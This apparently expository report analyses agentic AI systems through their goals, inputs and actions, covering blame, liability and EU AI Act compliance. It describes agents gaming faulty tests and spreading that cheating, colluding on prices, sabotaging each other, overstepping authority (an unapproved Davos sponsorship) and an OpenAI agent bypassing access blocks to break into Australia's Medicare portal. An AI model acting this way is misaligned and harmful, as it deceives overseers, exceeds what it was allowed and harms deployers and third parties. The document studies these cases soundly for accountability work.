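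Other systems alter themselves by design. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes programs in which one part performs the task and another can rewrite both parts, including its own method of rewriting. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes agents that edit the weights of their own language models overnight. They keep a change only if it passes a test on practice tasks set aside for that purpose. Of the four model sizes tried, only the 27-billion-parameter model found an edit that was kept.

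In the notation of the decision process, the goal, the set of actions and the policy now need a time index, written gₜ, Aₜ and πₜ. A description of the system must therefore state the time it applies to.

Alternatively, the analyst can draw the system's boundary more narrowly and treat the instruction and memory files as part of the environment. Reading them is then an ordinary input and editing them is an ordinary action, so the description of the model stays the same. The drawback is that the assigned goal becomes another file that the system can rewrite. A narrower boundary doesn't help with an agent that edits its own weights, because the weights produce its choices and can hardly count as its surroundings.

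A system may also be able to alter the measure of its own performance, which is supposed to belong to an outside observer. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a reward button when they like what a system does. The system can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want, a problem called wireheading. Similarly, if a shop judges its refund agent by the share of complaints closed within a day, and the agent can edit the closing dates, it could get a perfect score without settling any complaints.

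### Groups of agents

In a group, each agent's environment includes the other agents, and one agent's action is another's input. Miehling and colleagues argue that a whole system can therefore have abilities and risks that none of its members has.

In the simplest example, a planner agent divides a task and assigns part of it to a worker agent. Each agent only decides how to pursue a goal it was given, but the pair also creates a goal, because the planner sets the worker's goal. As such chains grow longer, the person's original request constrains the later goals less. If a shop asked a planner to cut costs and the planner told a refund agent to pay out less, the refund agent might refuse valid claims that the shop wanted to pay.

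Miehling and colleagues also suggest that agents could get better at noticing mistakes by telling each other how confident they are. Much of their support comes from research on the brain, child development and human groups, and they describe such abilities as possible rather than automatic.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides more direct evidence, at least about the risks. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were right about 85% of the time, and groups of other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. The agents in each group had the facts they needed between them but often failed to combine them.

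In another experiment, three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices through a public listings board when they didn't. Because maximising profit is an ordinary goal for a seller, someone who read a description of only one agent would have little reason to suspect a cartel.

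### How cheating spread between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one agent's misconduct affects others. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or point out the mistake in the tests. Cheating meant writing code to satisfy the mistaken test, for example by recognising that test's input and returning the wrong answer. The instructions forbade this.

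Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this early cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

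Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated anyway. Behaviour also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The largest experiment placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each. Over several rounds, each agent saw the latest code of its six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

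The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the neighbours' influence, because some problems could make cheating more likely throughout a network. However, the experiments that changed only the record also suggest that neighbours have an influence. Evidence on whether cheating persists is mixed. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

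A description of one of these agents would correctly list the shared record as an input, but it wouldn't show how often the record will contain a cheat. The agent's weights never changed. Its policy π(a | h) already gave cheating a high probability after any history h that included an accepted cheat. How often such histories arise depends on what the other agents do, and tests of agents working alone never produced them.

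A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share c of agents cheats in one round. An agent with six neighbours has at least one cheating neighbour with probability 1 − (1 − c)⁶, so the share in the next round is about

0.02 + 0.42 × [1 − (1 − c)⁶]

The share rises from 2% to 7%, 16%, 30% and then 39%. This calculation treats neighbours as independent and ignores the planted honest agents, so it isn't a forecast. But someone who never tested these agents alongside cheating neighbours would have measured 2%.

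### Describing the group as one system

The obvious remedy is to describe the whole team as one system. Its inputs are the programming problems, its actions are the submissions, and the shared record is part of its memory. A tendency to cheat is then an ordinary property of the team's policy. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames also allow this, since they can represent a corporation either as one agent or as several departments, each with its own options.

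This is legitimate, but it leaves out the messages between members, which offer some of the best chances to stop the cheating. After an honest teammate posted a warning, only 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, but 82% cheated when it had already marked the cheat as accepted. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. An analyst who looked only at the team's problems and submissions would miss the warnings and the importance of their timing.

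A group may also have no single goal. Anthropic told three agents each to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They began to sabotage each other's work, for example by disabling accounts, although 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Each agent had a clear goal, but no goal assigned to the group would explain the fighting.

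Groups are also harder to test. A developer can run one agent thousands of times, but Vaid's network experiment, with 9,167 agents, provided only 12 observations of a group. Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly shuffled links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, but the experiment had little statistical power to distinguish that difference from chance.

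## Assigning responsibility

Suppose the refund agent pays €150 for a parcel that the customer had received. The shop may want to know whether the agent handled the claim badly and who should bear the loss. These are separate questions, but describing the system's goals, inputs and actions helps answer both, because philosophers and lawyers consider similar things when they decide whether a person deserves blame.

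### Knowledge and control

Philosophers have traditionally held people responsible for an outcome only if they knew what they were doing and could control it. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under force or through ignorance. Russell and Norvig apply much the same standard to machines when they excuse an agent for what it couldn't perceive or do.

A system's inputs are usually evidence of what it could have known, its available actions of what it could have controlled, and its goals of what it intended. Intention isn't necessary for responsibility, but it usually makes a wrong more serious.

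| Part | Evidence of | Exception | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Knowledge | Culpable ignorance | It never opened the order record |
| Actions | Control | Omission | It didn't tell staff about a dangerous kettle |
| Goals | Intention | Harm foreseen but not intended | It paid invalid claims to keep customers happy, at the shop's expense |

The pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking is culpably ignorant. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is harmless. The doctor was sent literature warning of dire side effects for patients with a certain heart condition but was too lazy to read it, and a patient with that condition died. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities that someone who had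 read the warning would have assigned. An investigator should likewise check what the refund agent could have looked up, as well as what it received.

Omissions cause a different problem, because they don't appear in a record of the agent's actions. Suppose a customer reports that a new kettle gives electric shocks. The agent correctly refunds the money and closes the complaint, but doesn't escalate it. The shop keeps selling the kettle, and another customer gets hurt. None of the agent's recorded actions caused the injury, but escalating the complaint might have prevented it. The investigator therefore needs the list of actions the agent could have taken.

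Even that list isn't enough to assign responsibility, because every agent fails to do many useful things that aren't its job. The refund agent's failure to escalate deserves criticism if the shop's written rules require that staff see safety complaints. If the rules don't mention safety, the shop deserves at least some of the criticism for the omission.

Relying on intention can also mislead an investigator. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By the paper's definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed whether or not he did. Few people would excuse him for that reason. Lawyers call his attitude to the insurance money direct intent, and some also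 recognise an indirect intent that covers almost certain side effects, such as the loss of the car.

A refund agent that pays every persistent customer may resemble Bob. The goal it pursues is to avoid arguments, and the shop's losses are a side effect, so someone who looked only for a harmful goal would not find one.

### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also propose a way to put a number on blame. They compare the action a that the agent took with an alternative a′ that it could have taken. For a bad outcome φ, the difference between them is

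δ = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′))

where Pr(φ | a) is the probability that doing a results in φ. If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the difference counts as zero. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is then

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the cost of an action, which may include effort, time or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less these costs excuse the agent.

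Suppose that a wrong refund has probability 0.20 if the agent doesn't check the order record and 0.02 if it does. Checking costs 1 unit more than not checking, and N is 10. Then

δ = 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

blameworthiness = 0.18 × (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.162

The result would be 0.09 with N = 2 and about 0.178 with N = 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

The cost term matters most for omissions. Suppose a man lets someone else die because he would have had to give up his own life to save them. His choice changed the probability of the death by 1, the largest possible amount, but people don't usually blame him. If N is close to the cost of the rescue, the formula gives a degree of blame close to zero.

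The figure of 0.162 comes from comparing not checking with checking. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. The refund agent could also refuse every claim, which would reduce the probability of a wrong refund to zero. If refusing costs no more than paying, the agent's overall degree is therefore 0.20.

The formula measures blame for only one outcome, so this result doesn't mean that the agent should have refused everyone. The outcome "a wrong refund" leaves out the honest customers who would be denied refunds. If the outcome is "a wrong decision" instead, refusing without checking is wrong 80% of the time and is no longer a better alternative. If a check leaves only 2% of decisions wrong, the overall degree is then 0.162.

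The choice of outcome also matters when the same decision affects many cases. Over 100 claims, the probability of at least one wrong refund is about 0.87 with checks and almost exactly 1 without them, a difference of only 0.13. But checking would prevent 18 wrong refunds on average. For a policy that covers many customers, the size of the loss is a better outcome to use than whether any loss occurred.

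### Testing for intention

This formula does not include intention. For example, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if they only wanted to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately, and Ward and colleagues build on their definition.

The basic idea is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. For an outcome O, the main condition is

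E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O as a would have made it]

where U is the agent's utility and E the expected value, both according to the agent's own beliefs. In words, some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent if it also produced O.

People often act for several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, even if no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. The definition therefore allows O to be part of a larger set of outcomes that together satisfy the condition. The set must contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

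The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee may resist attempts to switch it off before it finishes. If it would stop resisting once something else guaranteed that it stayed on, it intends to stay on, even though its only ultimate goal is to deliver the coffee.

An outside observer usually can't observe an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

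Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with a video game in which an agent can collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers later placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

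The method has also been tried on the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This change means that, by the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

The method can go wrong when changing a prompt alters more than the outcome the tester wants to hold fixed. In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. More plausibly, the added sentence made the request look suspicious.

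The same problem would affect a test of the refund agent. To find out whether it pays late claims to keep customers happy, the shop could have a simulated customer write that they will be happy with or without a refund. If the agent then refuses the claim, that suggests it had been paying to please customers. But it might instead have taken the message to mean that the customer had dropped the claim, so the shop should try several wordings.

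### From the system's conduct to human accountability

A score of 0.162 rates the agent's choice, but it doesn't determine who should answer for the result. Holding someone to account means requiring them to explain themselves, compensate the victim or accept punishment. A refund agent can produce an explanation, but it has no money to compensate the victim, and it's hard to see what punishing it would achieve.

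An agent can also cause harm without making a bad choice. If the shop doesn't give it access to order records, the agent may handle every claim as well as it can and still wrongly pay one in five. The formula also applies to the shop's choice to run the agent without those records. If connecting them would lower the probability of a wrong refund from 0.20 to 0.02 at little cost, the shop's degree of blameworthiness for such a refund is close to 0.18.

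One can find the people whose choices matter by asking who set each of the system's goals, inputs and controllable actions. The main candidates are the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Users and outsiders can also affect the system's inputs.

| Part | Example | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | "Settle complaints under the shop's written rules" | The shop, as deployer |
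| Habits from training | Giving in to customers who ask twice | The language model's provider |
| Access to inputs | No connection to order records | The shop, or a provider that sells the agent ready-made |
| Content of inputs | A false claim; a forged delivery notice | The customer, as user; an outsider |
| Available actions | A payment tool with a €200 limit | The shop, or the tool's provider |

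Setting an agentic system's goal, inputs or possible actions doesn't automatically make someone responsible for the harm. A customer who lies to the agent has clearly done wrong, but every shop should expect some false claims, so the shop's precautions also matter. The provider of a general-purpose model may have had no way to know that a shop would use it to pay refunds.

Blame is harder to divide when each party relies on the other. Suppose 20% of unchecked refunds are wrong. The provider could build a fraud check into the agent, and the shop's staff could check payments themselves. Each check would independently catch 95% of the wrong refunds. Each party skips its check because it believes the other is doing one.

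If only the provider skips its check, the probability of a wrong refund rises from 0.0005 to 0.01, a difference of 0.0095. The same is true if only the shop skips its check. If both skip, the probability is 0.20. Together they could have lowered it to 0.0005, a difference of 0.1995, which is about ten times the sum of their separate differences.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which fishermen exhaust a stock of fish. Each may justifiably believe that the others will overfish anyway, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness, although as a group they could have saved the stock. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that existing measures of how responsibility spreads through a group could help divide the blame, but leave this to further research.

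The responsibility of the shop and the provider depends partly on what each should have known. If the agent's manual states plainly that the agent has no fraud check, the shop had no good reason to rely on one. The shop's check was the only one available, and its difference rises to 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave no one responsible for what they do. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame the maker or operator, and it makes little sense to blame the machine. Matthias called this the "responsibility gap". In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about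 autonomous weapons.

Responsibility depends largely on what a person has to foresee. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't need to know whom it will bite, and a shop doesn't need to predict which claim its agent will get wrong. Some legal scholars similarly argue that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class, even if particular failures aren't. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, agrees that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

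In another reply, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots such as self-driving cars usually act in collaboration with people, who supervise them and can update or stop them. On this view, responsibility lies mainly with the supervisors, much as a manager answers for a team. This describes a shop whose staff review refunds every day well, but it is weaker when an agent makes thousands of decisions before anyone looks, because the supposed supervisor may have had no real chance to intervene.

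Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). Closing one doesn't close the others. A law that makes the shop compensate every victim, for example, wouldn't help a customer who wants to know why the agent accused them of fraud.

Compensation also doesn't satisfy people who want a wrongdoer punished. If an autonomous system causes a death and no person was even careless, there may be nobody who deserves punishment, however much the public wants it. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "retribution gap" in 2016.

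The responsibility gap seems small for most of the refund agent's mistakes, because the shop can predict what kinds of mistakes it will make and limit their number and size. Matthias's argument is stronger for harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, though even then it may be fair to make someone pay compensation.

### Proposals from lawyers

Legal liability doesn't always require moral blame, so lawyers can sometimes avoid disputes about blame. Disputes about intention are harder to avoid because many laws depend on it. If only people can have intentions, a company might escape liability by having an AI system do what its employees are legally forbidden to do.

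In a 2024 essay, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that the law should deal with the people who design, deploy and use the programs. In their view, a court can either ascribe an intention, for example by presuming that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or apply an objective standard of behaviour, such as reasonable care.

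In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay dispute the claim that AI systems can't have legally relevant intentions. They argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case, a man agreed in writing to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American statutes on electronic contracts similarly allow software to make binding agreements without anyone reviewing them. Gervais and Nay argue that the decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent.

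Gervais and Nay propose that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute that conduct to a human or corporate principal, using existing rules on agents, employees and companies. The system would not become a legal person. They think this achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood without implying that the system has moral standing.

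These two positions are closer than they first appear. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's essay both as an example of denying that AI systems have intentions and for the point that the law can ascribe intentions to them. Both proposals place liability on people and companies, but they could lead to different results. Suppose the refund agent repeatedly gives customers a false date for the end of the return period, which saves the shop money. Under a standard of reasonable care, the shop might escape liability by showing that it had tested the agent properly. If a court treated the false statements as intentional and attributed them to the shop, careful testing might not protect it.

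An agent may go far beyond what anyone authorised, so the principal's responsibility for its actions needs a limit. Yao looks for that limit in how the person and the system interact, and distinguishes three kinds of interaction.

| Interaction | What happens | Relevant law |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
| Collaborative planning | A person sets the objective and the system chooses the means, or the system recommends and a person carries it out | Rules on independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
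| Autonomous drift | The system changes its own subgoals or acts without confirming | Rules on employees who depart from their duties; strict product liability |

Yao's example of a person setting the objective comes from a March 2026 report in the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In terms of the three-part description, Heyneman had authorised the goal but not the action the agent chose.

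According to Yao, the legal question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user and the agent shared, or a route the agent chose without presenting it to the user. Yao would answer it mainly from the log of their interaction. A log is good evidence of what the user asked for and whether the agent sought confirmation, but, like the refund agent's log of inputs, it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

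An incident can also change category as it unfolds. Yao describes an agent whose operator let it contribute to software projects and write a blog with little supervision. After a maintainer rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The interaction began as collaborative planning, because the operator had set a broad objective, but nobody reviewed the attack before it appeared.

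Yao assigns responsibility for drift partly by the rules for employees. An employer is generally liable for harm an employee causes in the course of work, including during a small detour, but not for a "frolic", where the employee goes off on private business. These rules fit AI systems less well, because AI systems have no private business and can't pay damages. Alone, the rules would leave victims uncompensated in the most extreme cases, so Yao also includes strict product liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

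Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. It would require systems to check the limits on a task, disclose gaps in their knowledge, confirm their understanding as they work and keep records that investigators can use. A refund agent that met this standard would be less likely to pay a doubtful €150 claim. If it did pay one, the shop could more easily find out why.

Yao reports that a California law, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A shop, for example, couldn't escape a claim just by arguing that its agent had acted by itself. Defendants can still raise other disputes, such as whether the system caused the harm. The law rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap but doesn't determine how a provider and a deployer should share the damages.

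### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs.

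OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or deleted any data.

Information Age dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page gives 18 June, which was still the date in California.

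The press accounts omit some facts that an investigator would need. The last column of the table lists those that seem not to be public.

| Part | Reported | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Research medical spending | The exact instructions and any limits on methods |
| Pursued goal | The agent tried a second agency after failing at the first | Whether its training rewarded getting non-public data |
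| Inputs | The agent repeatedly met access blocks | The text it received at each block |
| Actions | It ran instructions on the server, read files and wrote a test file | What limits OpenAI had placed on its internet access |

The blocks matter most for the knowledge condition. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly bypassed them. If they came with a message that access required authorisation, the agent had clear evidence that it shouldn't continue. A generic error message would be much weaker evidence, because agents often have to work around ordinary faults. The control condition is easier to assess. Unless its instructions ruled this out, the agent could have stopped and reported that some of the data wasn't available.

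OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites Reuters. That may well be true of the company, but it doesn't settle what the agent intended in Ward and colleagues' sense. To test this, OpenAI could repeat the task with all the spending data supplied at the start. If the agent no longer broke into the portal, that would suggest it had intended to gain access in order to get the data. Outsiders probably can't run the test, because the model was for internal use only.

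It is fairly easy to establish who set each part. OpenAI developed the model, ran it and gave it access to the internet. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. Services Australia was responsible for the weakness in its portal but had no influence over the agent's task or safeguards.

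Probably no one at OpenAI foresaw this break-in, but the company's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, two billion runs would produce about 20 break-ins. A developer working at that scale has to plan for very unlikely events, so the responsibility gap is a weak excuse here. Calculating a degree of blameworthiness would require the probability of a break-in with and without the missing safeguards, and the cost of those safeguards. The press accounts contain none of these figures.

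OpenAI's handling of the incident afterwards is easier to judge, because it involved only human decisions. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. By August, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and could have reported it, so they met both traditional conditions of responsibility. A government review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate. (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

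Most of the legal proposals would hold OpenAI responsible, but on different grounds. Gervais and Nay's approach would attribute the agent's conduct to the company, while a standard of reasonable care would focus on the missing safeguards. Yao would probably classify the break-in as autonomous drift, at least if the instructions didn't authorise it. Strict product liability fits poorly because OpenAI hadn't sold the model to anyone. California's rule would prevent the company from using the agent's autonomy as a defence in a civil case there, but it doesn't govern Australian criminal law.

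In Australia, the review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. According to Bot Mutiny, it also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Offences of this kind usually apply when someone acting for a company commits a crime and the company had no adequate measures to stop it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that managers intended the crime. To cover a case like the Medicare breach, lawmakers would have to decide whether an AI agent can count as acting for a company, and whether its conduct can be a crime if the law doesn't recognise it as having intentions.

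## Checking compliance

A shop that uses a refund agent has legal duties even if the agent never harms anyone. In the European Union, many of these duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The rules that apply depend largely on what the system is for, what it can do and whom it affects. A description of the agent's goals, inputs and controllable actions supplies much but not all of this information.

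### How the AI Act describes an AI system

Under the Act, an AI system runs on a machine, has "explicit or implicit objectives" and uses its inputs to work out what outputs to produce. Those outputs can affect a physical or virtual environment. The definition also mentions autonomy and the ability to adapt. It closely resembles the OECD's definition, and both already name objectives, inputs and outputs.

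The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and a system could produce any of these without acting on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies that provide agents, argues that the words about influencing an environment cover agents' added ability to change things outside themselves by using tools. On this reading, the definition covers both the refund agent's decision to pay and the payment.

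The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. In its official question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions are sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

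Some rules already apply to the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, its provider has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. Nannini and colleagues interpret this duty as also protecting other people the agent contacts, such as a courier emailed about a lost parcel. The Commission considers the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. An agent that pressured confused customers into dropping valid claims might break these bans if the pressure was likely to cause significant harm.

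Most of the Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring for loans and sorting job applications as examples of the listed purposes, which don't include settling complaints about kettles.

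### The intended purpose

Classification depends heavily on the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This adds another meaning of "goal" to those already described. So neither the shop's instruction to its agent nor the goal the agent actually pursues decides the classification.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation of the system promotes them. If the provider's materials describe a system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses. A provider that advertises its refund agent as able to "make any decision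 about any person" could therefore have put a high-risk system on the market.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also extends the high-risk rules to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore can't make a recruitment system low-risk by having separate agents read the CVs, add up the scores and send the invitations.

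These guidelines aren't final. The Act required the European Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft only appeared on 19 May. The Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, gives 23 July as the end of the consultation, a month later than lawyers reported in May. The Commission doesn't seem to have adopted a final version by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably follow them.

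The deadlines have also changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 29 May 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliament timeline, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the duty to disclose that a system is AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as recruitment |
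| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

The law presumes that a high-risk system complies with the Act's requirements if it meets the official standards for them. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Until they appear, providers have to work out for themselves what requirements such as effective human oversight mean for an agent.

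### Taking an inventory

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on its domain, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects, and much less on its internal design. Most agents consist of a language model that calls tools, but one that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings has only transparency duties under the Act. A provider's first task is therefore to make a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect.

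For each tool, the provider then asks four questions:

1. Does it process personal data? If so, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies.
2. Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart thermostat? The Data Act may give the user rights over the data.
3. Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform? The Digital Services Act may apply.
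4. Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance? That sector has its own rules.

The agent types Nannini and colleagues analyse include a customer-service agent very similar to the shop's. It searches a knowledge base, retrieves order histories, writes replies, processes refunds and escalates difficult cases. They link it to the AI Act's transparency rules and the GDPR, and to the Digital Services Act if it operates on a platform. It becomes high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions. The table applies their method to the refund agent.

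| Action | Data | Connected system | People affected | Main legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and answer a complaint | Name, message | Chat or email service | Customer; anyone the message mentions | Does the customer know it is AI? Is reading the message lawful? |
| Look up an order | Address, purchases | Order database | Customer; the recipient of a gift | Does the agent need all of this data? |
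| Refund up to €200 | Payment details | Payment service | Customer | Do payment rules apply? |
| Escalate | The complaint and the agent's notes | Ticket system | Customer; the employee who takes over | Who may read the notes? |
| Save a note to memory | Summary of the complaint | Memory store | Customer | When does the shop delete it? |

Two of these columns go beyond the three-part description, which treats connected systems as background and doesn't list the people affected. The recipient of a gift, for example, never writes to the agent or gets money from it. A list of the agent's inputs would include her only as a line in an order record, if at all, but she still has rights over her address.

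Saving a note is also easy to overlook, because nobody outside the shop sees it happen. Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026 that treats persistent memory as a serious privacy risk. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, the guidance requires memory to be separated by user and task, strictly time-limited and deletable on request. Under the same guidance, the organisation that deploys an agent and determines why it processes data is responsible for that processing, however autonomous the agent is.

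For an agent with a code interpreter, the inventory has to list what the interpreter can access instead of everything it might do. A provider that can't set limits on that access doesn't know which laws apply to its system.

### Twelve steps

Nannini and colleagues place the inventory within a sequence of twelve steps for providers, which they number from 0 to 11.

| Step | Task | Example or detail |
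|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decide whether the product is an AI system, and how many it contains | A main agent with three helpers could be one system or four |
| 1 | Find out who provides the underlying model and get its documentation | The model's known weaknesses become part of the agent's risk assessment |
| 2 | Classify the system as high-risk or not, and record the reasons | Refunds: probably not high-risk |
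| 3 | Set up quality management | It must cover the agent's behaviour after release |
| 4 | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | State which actions need a person's approval |
| 5 | Manage data, including data the agent gathers while running | Decide when a log of complaints becomes training data |
| 6 | Provide logging, transparency and human oversight | Let the shop adjust which actions the agent takes alone |
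| 7 | Secure the system | Restrict its permissions outside the model |
| 8 | Check whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies | It covers software sold with a network connection |
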